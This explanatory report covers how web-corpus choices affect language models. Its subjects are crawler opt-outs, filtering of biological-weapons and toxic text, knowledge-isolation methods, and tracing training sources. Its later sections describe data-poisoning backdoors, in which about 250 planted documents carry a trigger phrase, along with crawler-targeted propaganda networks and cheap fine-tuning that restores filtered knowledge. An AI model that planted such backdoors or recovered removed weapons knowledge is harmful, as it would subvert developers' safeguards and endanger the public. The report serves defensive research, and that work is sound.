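No study has traced a change in a model's values to website opt-outs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the political make-up of FineWeb as more sites refused crawlers, but did not train models on the earlier and later text. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without the refused sites, but tested the models' knowledge, not their values. The claim that opt-outs make chatbots more partisan combines the first study's findings about text with the second study's findings about models, which did not measure partisanship.

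A general shift to the left or right would probably be small. When Feng and colleagues trained models only on partisan text in the final stage, most of the models' scores moved by just a point or two on a 20-point scale. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, using an audience-based measure, estimated that text from partisan sites rose by about three percentage points. The direction of any resulting bias is also uncertain. Their figures for news outlets show slightly more hyperpartisan text from the right than from the left, while left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the corpora behind Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. A shift to the right would therefore make a corpus look less balanced by the outlet figures but more balanced by the document counts.

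Opt-outs could matter more in a language where the government runs many of the news sites. Suppose, using invented figures, that state media supply 18% of the text in a language, independent news supplies 22% and other pages supply the rest. If opt-outs remove 58% of the independent news, matching the share of neutral outlets that refused crawlers in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, and state media don't opt out, the state's share of all text rises only from 18% to about 21%, but its share of the news text rises from 45% to 66%. Independent outlets in such a language may refuse crawlers less often. Still, the experiment with Llama 2 suggests that such a change could affect answers about politics even when the corpus as a whole looks much the same.

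Researchers could begin to test this by giving the 239 policy statements to a pair of models like those of Fan and colleagues. This would take little compute, but at 1.5 billion parameters the models' answers might be too inconsistent to reveal a small difference. A more sensitive test would use larger models and questions about events after 2023, in several languages, before and after both models receive the same post-training.

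## 2023 to 2026: how the choice of corpus affects control over a model

Post-training can quickly change a model's answers, but it rarely erases what the model learned in pretraining. A chatbot that refuses questions about making pathogens may still contain the answers, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to recover them. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining corpus.

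### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on dual-use biology, which can help both vaccine researchers and people who want to make weapons. They started with DCLM, the web corpus that Tice and colleagues also used. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and software searched the corpus for them. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.4% of the total. This would include the local newspaper's flood report if it mentioned pathogens in the water and one other listed term. In a milder version, a trained classifier rechecked flagged documents during the last stage of pretraining, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

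O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filters caused no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

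The filtered models also resisted retraining on the kind of text that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

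Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Someone who can run it can probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering the training data gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they also received the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web has a similar weakness. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two resisted retraining together with a prompt that contained the information. The team also tried adding false biology to the training text. This didn't improve on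 filtering, and further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

### When toxic text helps

Filtering has a less clear effect on offensive language. In 2023 experiments with The Pile, Longpre and colleagues found that a toxicity filter that kept 91% of the text reduced a combined score for toxic output by 18%. It also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

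Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether that lost understanding matters later. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the text. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so any change came from the added posts. The table compares the model trained without 4chan and the one trained with 10%, before and after attempts to make them less toxic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

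| Treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, then pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. The side effects depend on how far this direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Li and colleagues call the largest overlap a concept's entanglement:

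$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here *v* is a vector of length one that gives a concept's direction. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.5 with medical vocabulary. Pushing 10 units against toxicity then also moves the medical concept by 5 units, compared with 1 unit if the overlap were 0.1. In a toy model, concepts with more training examples became less entangled. Li and colleagues argue that training on some toxic text likewise makes a model's representation of toxicity more distinct, so developers can suppress it without damaging much else.

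The experiments show the benefit of adding 4chan data more clearly than they explain it. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from a model's internal activity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan than for the clean model, although a few parts of the model improved more. Strong steering raised prediction error on ordinary text more for the model trained with 4chan, from 2.62 to 3.23, than for the clean model, from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering seems the better trade-off, with an error of 2.65. Steering became less effective again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues, whose models were small, warn that the best proportion will differ for other models.

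The two papers can both be right because they study different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on such knowledge. A model can pick it up from many kinds of text, and may need to recognise the behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

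The results on AI's portrayal fit this distinction only partly. Tice and colleagues reduced a propensity by removing web text about AI, which is unexpected under the theory. But they also found that a model exposed to stories about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training, much as Li's models did.

### Filters at leading labs

AI companies use such filters but publish little about them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had filtered the data for its open-weight model with a weapons-knowledge screen built for GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering used, which makes their results hard to compare.

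Anthropic has published more detail than most. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

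Performance on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that have a great deal. Choosing a filter was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents gave slightly worse results when the team used it as a second check on the real corpus.

Another approach is to filter only the dangerous words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their software labelled each token in FineWeb-Edu as medical or not. In one version, the model could see medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Either way, the model could still learn from the rest of the page.

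Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained with placeholders was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This supports the distinction between knowledge and propensities, since a model doesn't always need to know a subject to decline to discuss it.

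Anthropic has nevertheless decided against relying on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, said in 2026 that narrow filters had little effect and that broad ones would probably remove too much ordinary biology and chemistry. He also expects models to look up more of what they don't know. Instead, the company uses classifiers to screen prompts and answers, which it can do because its models run on its own servers. Wei didn't publish the experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether a more precise filter would have done better.

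*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents GRAM, a method that might avoid the choice between safety and usefulness. Anthropic developed it with the company AE Studio. The model gets a separate block of neurons for each risky subject. When training reaches a text on virology, only the virology block learns from it, and the developer can later delete that block or keep it for a vetted laboratory. Four blocks, each on or off, give 16 versions of a model from one training run. In models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a block worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. The tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model it offers to customers.

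Results from biology cast doubt on how long such protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict protein sequences much as a language model predicts text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins, but they still predicted others nearly as well. Further training on the missing sequences restored the ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The attack that failed in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly as much at typical rental prices, so cost doesn't explain why one attack worked and the other failed. One possible reason is that public databases hold viral sequences in a form suited to training, whereas useful text on weapons is scattered and hard to judge.

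The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) summarizes this work and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that releasing weights is acceptable. For protein models, at least, filtering isn't a sufficient reason. *DETER* (2026) explores a stronger version of filtering for language models, which uses the excluded text instead of discarding it. At intervals during pretraining, the method adjusts the model to make the subject of that text harder to teach later.

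### Who should do the filtering

Common Crawl leaves filtering decisions to the people who use its archive, and both *Deep Ignorance* and Li's experiment mostly support this policy. O'Brien and colleagues could remove dangerous biology after the crawl with little downside, and they needed examples of it to build their filter. Li's results suggest that the best amount of toxic text may be more than zero and has to be found by experiment, which would be impossible if Common Crawl had already deleted that text.

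Central deletion would also carry a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the methods for removing dangerous knowledge can remove any other knowledge, and that someone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers noticing. A filtering mistake at Common Crawl would affect a large part of the industry, rather than just one company's models.

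But the policy works only if developers do the filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future versions. Smaller teams may not have the means to do more. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone, and slow to give results.

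Anyone who wants to put the removed knowledge back into an open-weight model can also still use Common Crawl's archive. Deleting the relevant pages would hinder them only slightly, because most of the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out is ordinary science that journals and other websites also publish.

### Tracing an answer to the corpus

A developer who knows which documents taught a model something unwanted can remove them before training the next one. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for such documents by searching everything the Allen Institute's Olmo models trained on, 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest. When a user asks where an answer came from, the tool works as follows:

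1. It finds every passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training text, and keeps the longest version of each match.
2. It ranks the passages by how unlikely their words are, and keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and sorts the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole conversation.

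The search takes four and a half seconds on average because the institute has indexed the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

The score in the second step is the product of how often each token occurs in the training text:

$$P(\text{passage}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)$$

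Suppose one matching passage has eight common tokens, each making up a twentieth of all text, and another has five rarer tokens, each making up a thousandth. The first has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the second 10⁻¹⁵. The tool ranks the second higher, although it is shorter, because a match on unusual words is less likely to be a coincidence.

If an Olmo model repeated a distinctive sentence from the local newspaper's flood report, OLMoTrace could show the user the report and often its web address. The match would prove that the sentence was in the training text, but not that the model learned it from this copy or would have answered differently without it. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't interpret a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A model can also compose a common sentence without copying it, even if that sentence appears in thousands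 of documents.

The lack of a match proves even less, because the tool misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens. The tool would probably also find fewer matches for a model like Apertus, whose training method reduces word-for-word memorisation.

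To establish a cause, researchers have to retrain the model without the documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did for a whole subject. Retraining for each document would cost far too much. Other methods estimate a document's influence from the model's internal calculations, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. In practice, a search can suggest which group of documents to remove, and a smaller training run can test whether removing them helps.

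Outsiders can do neither for a closed model, because they don't have its training text. They could search Common Crawl for a sentence from a chatbot's answer, but a match would show only that the sentence was on the web. The company might have filtered that page out, or obtained the sentence from a licensed archive. The company could run a tool like OLMoTrace, but it has reasons not to offer it to the public. As Liu and colleagues note, such a tool makes copyrighted text and personal data in the corpus easier to find, and a company facing a copyright lawsuit would give the other side evidence by releasing one.

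### Text planted for crawlers

The open web also lets strangers deliberately influence a model. Anyone can set up a website, edit a wiki or post on a forum, and a general crawler doesn't check who wrote a page or why. An attacker can't choose which pages a crawl collects or a filter keeps, but doesn't need access to the developer's computers.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of documents to poison a large corpus as a small one. Developers had thought larger corpora were safer because they assumed an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden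 behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. In further experiments, including one in which the hidden behaviour was switching from English to German, the number of harmful documents also mattered much more than their share. So collecting more web text doesn't reduce the danger, and it gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

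The 250-document result has limits that make the attack less alarming. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training text, so none were lost to crawling or filtering. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one. Both behaviours are simple, and a more complex one may need more documents. Their models trained on roughly 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Olmo 3 7B trained on more than 800, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that ratio.

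The finding also does not apply directly to propaganda. A backdoor's trigger phrase hardly occurs outside the planted documents, so the model learns about it only from them. But a false claim about a war competes with all the other text about that war in the corpus, and its effect probably depends on its share of that text. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers with 6,400 scripted Chinese news articles, but the model had been trained on little other text in that language.

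The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so the project suspects they are written for crawlers. Misinformation sites rarely block AI crawlers.

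Tests of the network's effect have produced different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation. The researchers think chatbots draw on such sites mainly when they can find little else on a question. Test results therefore depend heavily on the choice of questions. Many of these chatbots could also search the web, so neither result shows that the claims came from a pretraining corpus.

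Common Crawl's ranking offers some protection against such networks because sites that link mainly to one another score poorly. But it doesn't protect against text posted on a popular forum or wiki, which benefits from the whole site's rank.

### Inspection and exposure

Publishing a corpus could help attackers as well as inspectors. If the filters are public, an attacker can check in advance whether a planted page would pass them, and later search the corpus to see whether it did. But keeping the corpus secret doesn't keep planted text out, because closed developers collect pages from the same web. Their models are exposed to most of the same tampering, and only their own staff can search the training data for it.

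Souly and colleagues think that publicity favours defenders, because an attacker has to choose the documents first and a defender can examine both the corpus and the model afterwards. That is probably true once someone has noticed a model behaving strangely, since a tool like OLMoTrace could then find documents containing the suspicious phrase within seconds. Such a tool is much less likely to help beforehand, because 250 documents among three billion are nearly impossible to find without knowing what to look for. An open corpus therefore helps more with investigating tampering than with preventing it, and that benefit seems to justify the added help to attackers.

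The argument for publishing is weaker when the text is dangerous, because a collection of everything a safety filter rejected would save an attacker the work of assembling one. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* says that its team kept the removed sequences, the model weights and the retraining code private.

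Withholding this text makes the filters harder to audit. Dodge and colleagues needed the rejected pages to show what C4's word list had wrongly removed. A filter for dangerous biology may likewise remove public-health advice or local news about an outbreak. Developers could let vetted auditors read the rejected documents and, for everyone else, publish counts of those documents by subject, language and type of website.
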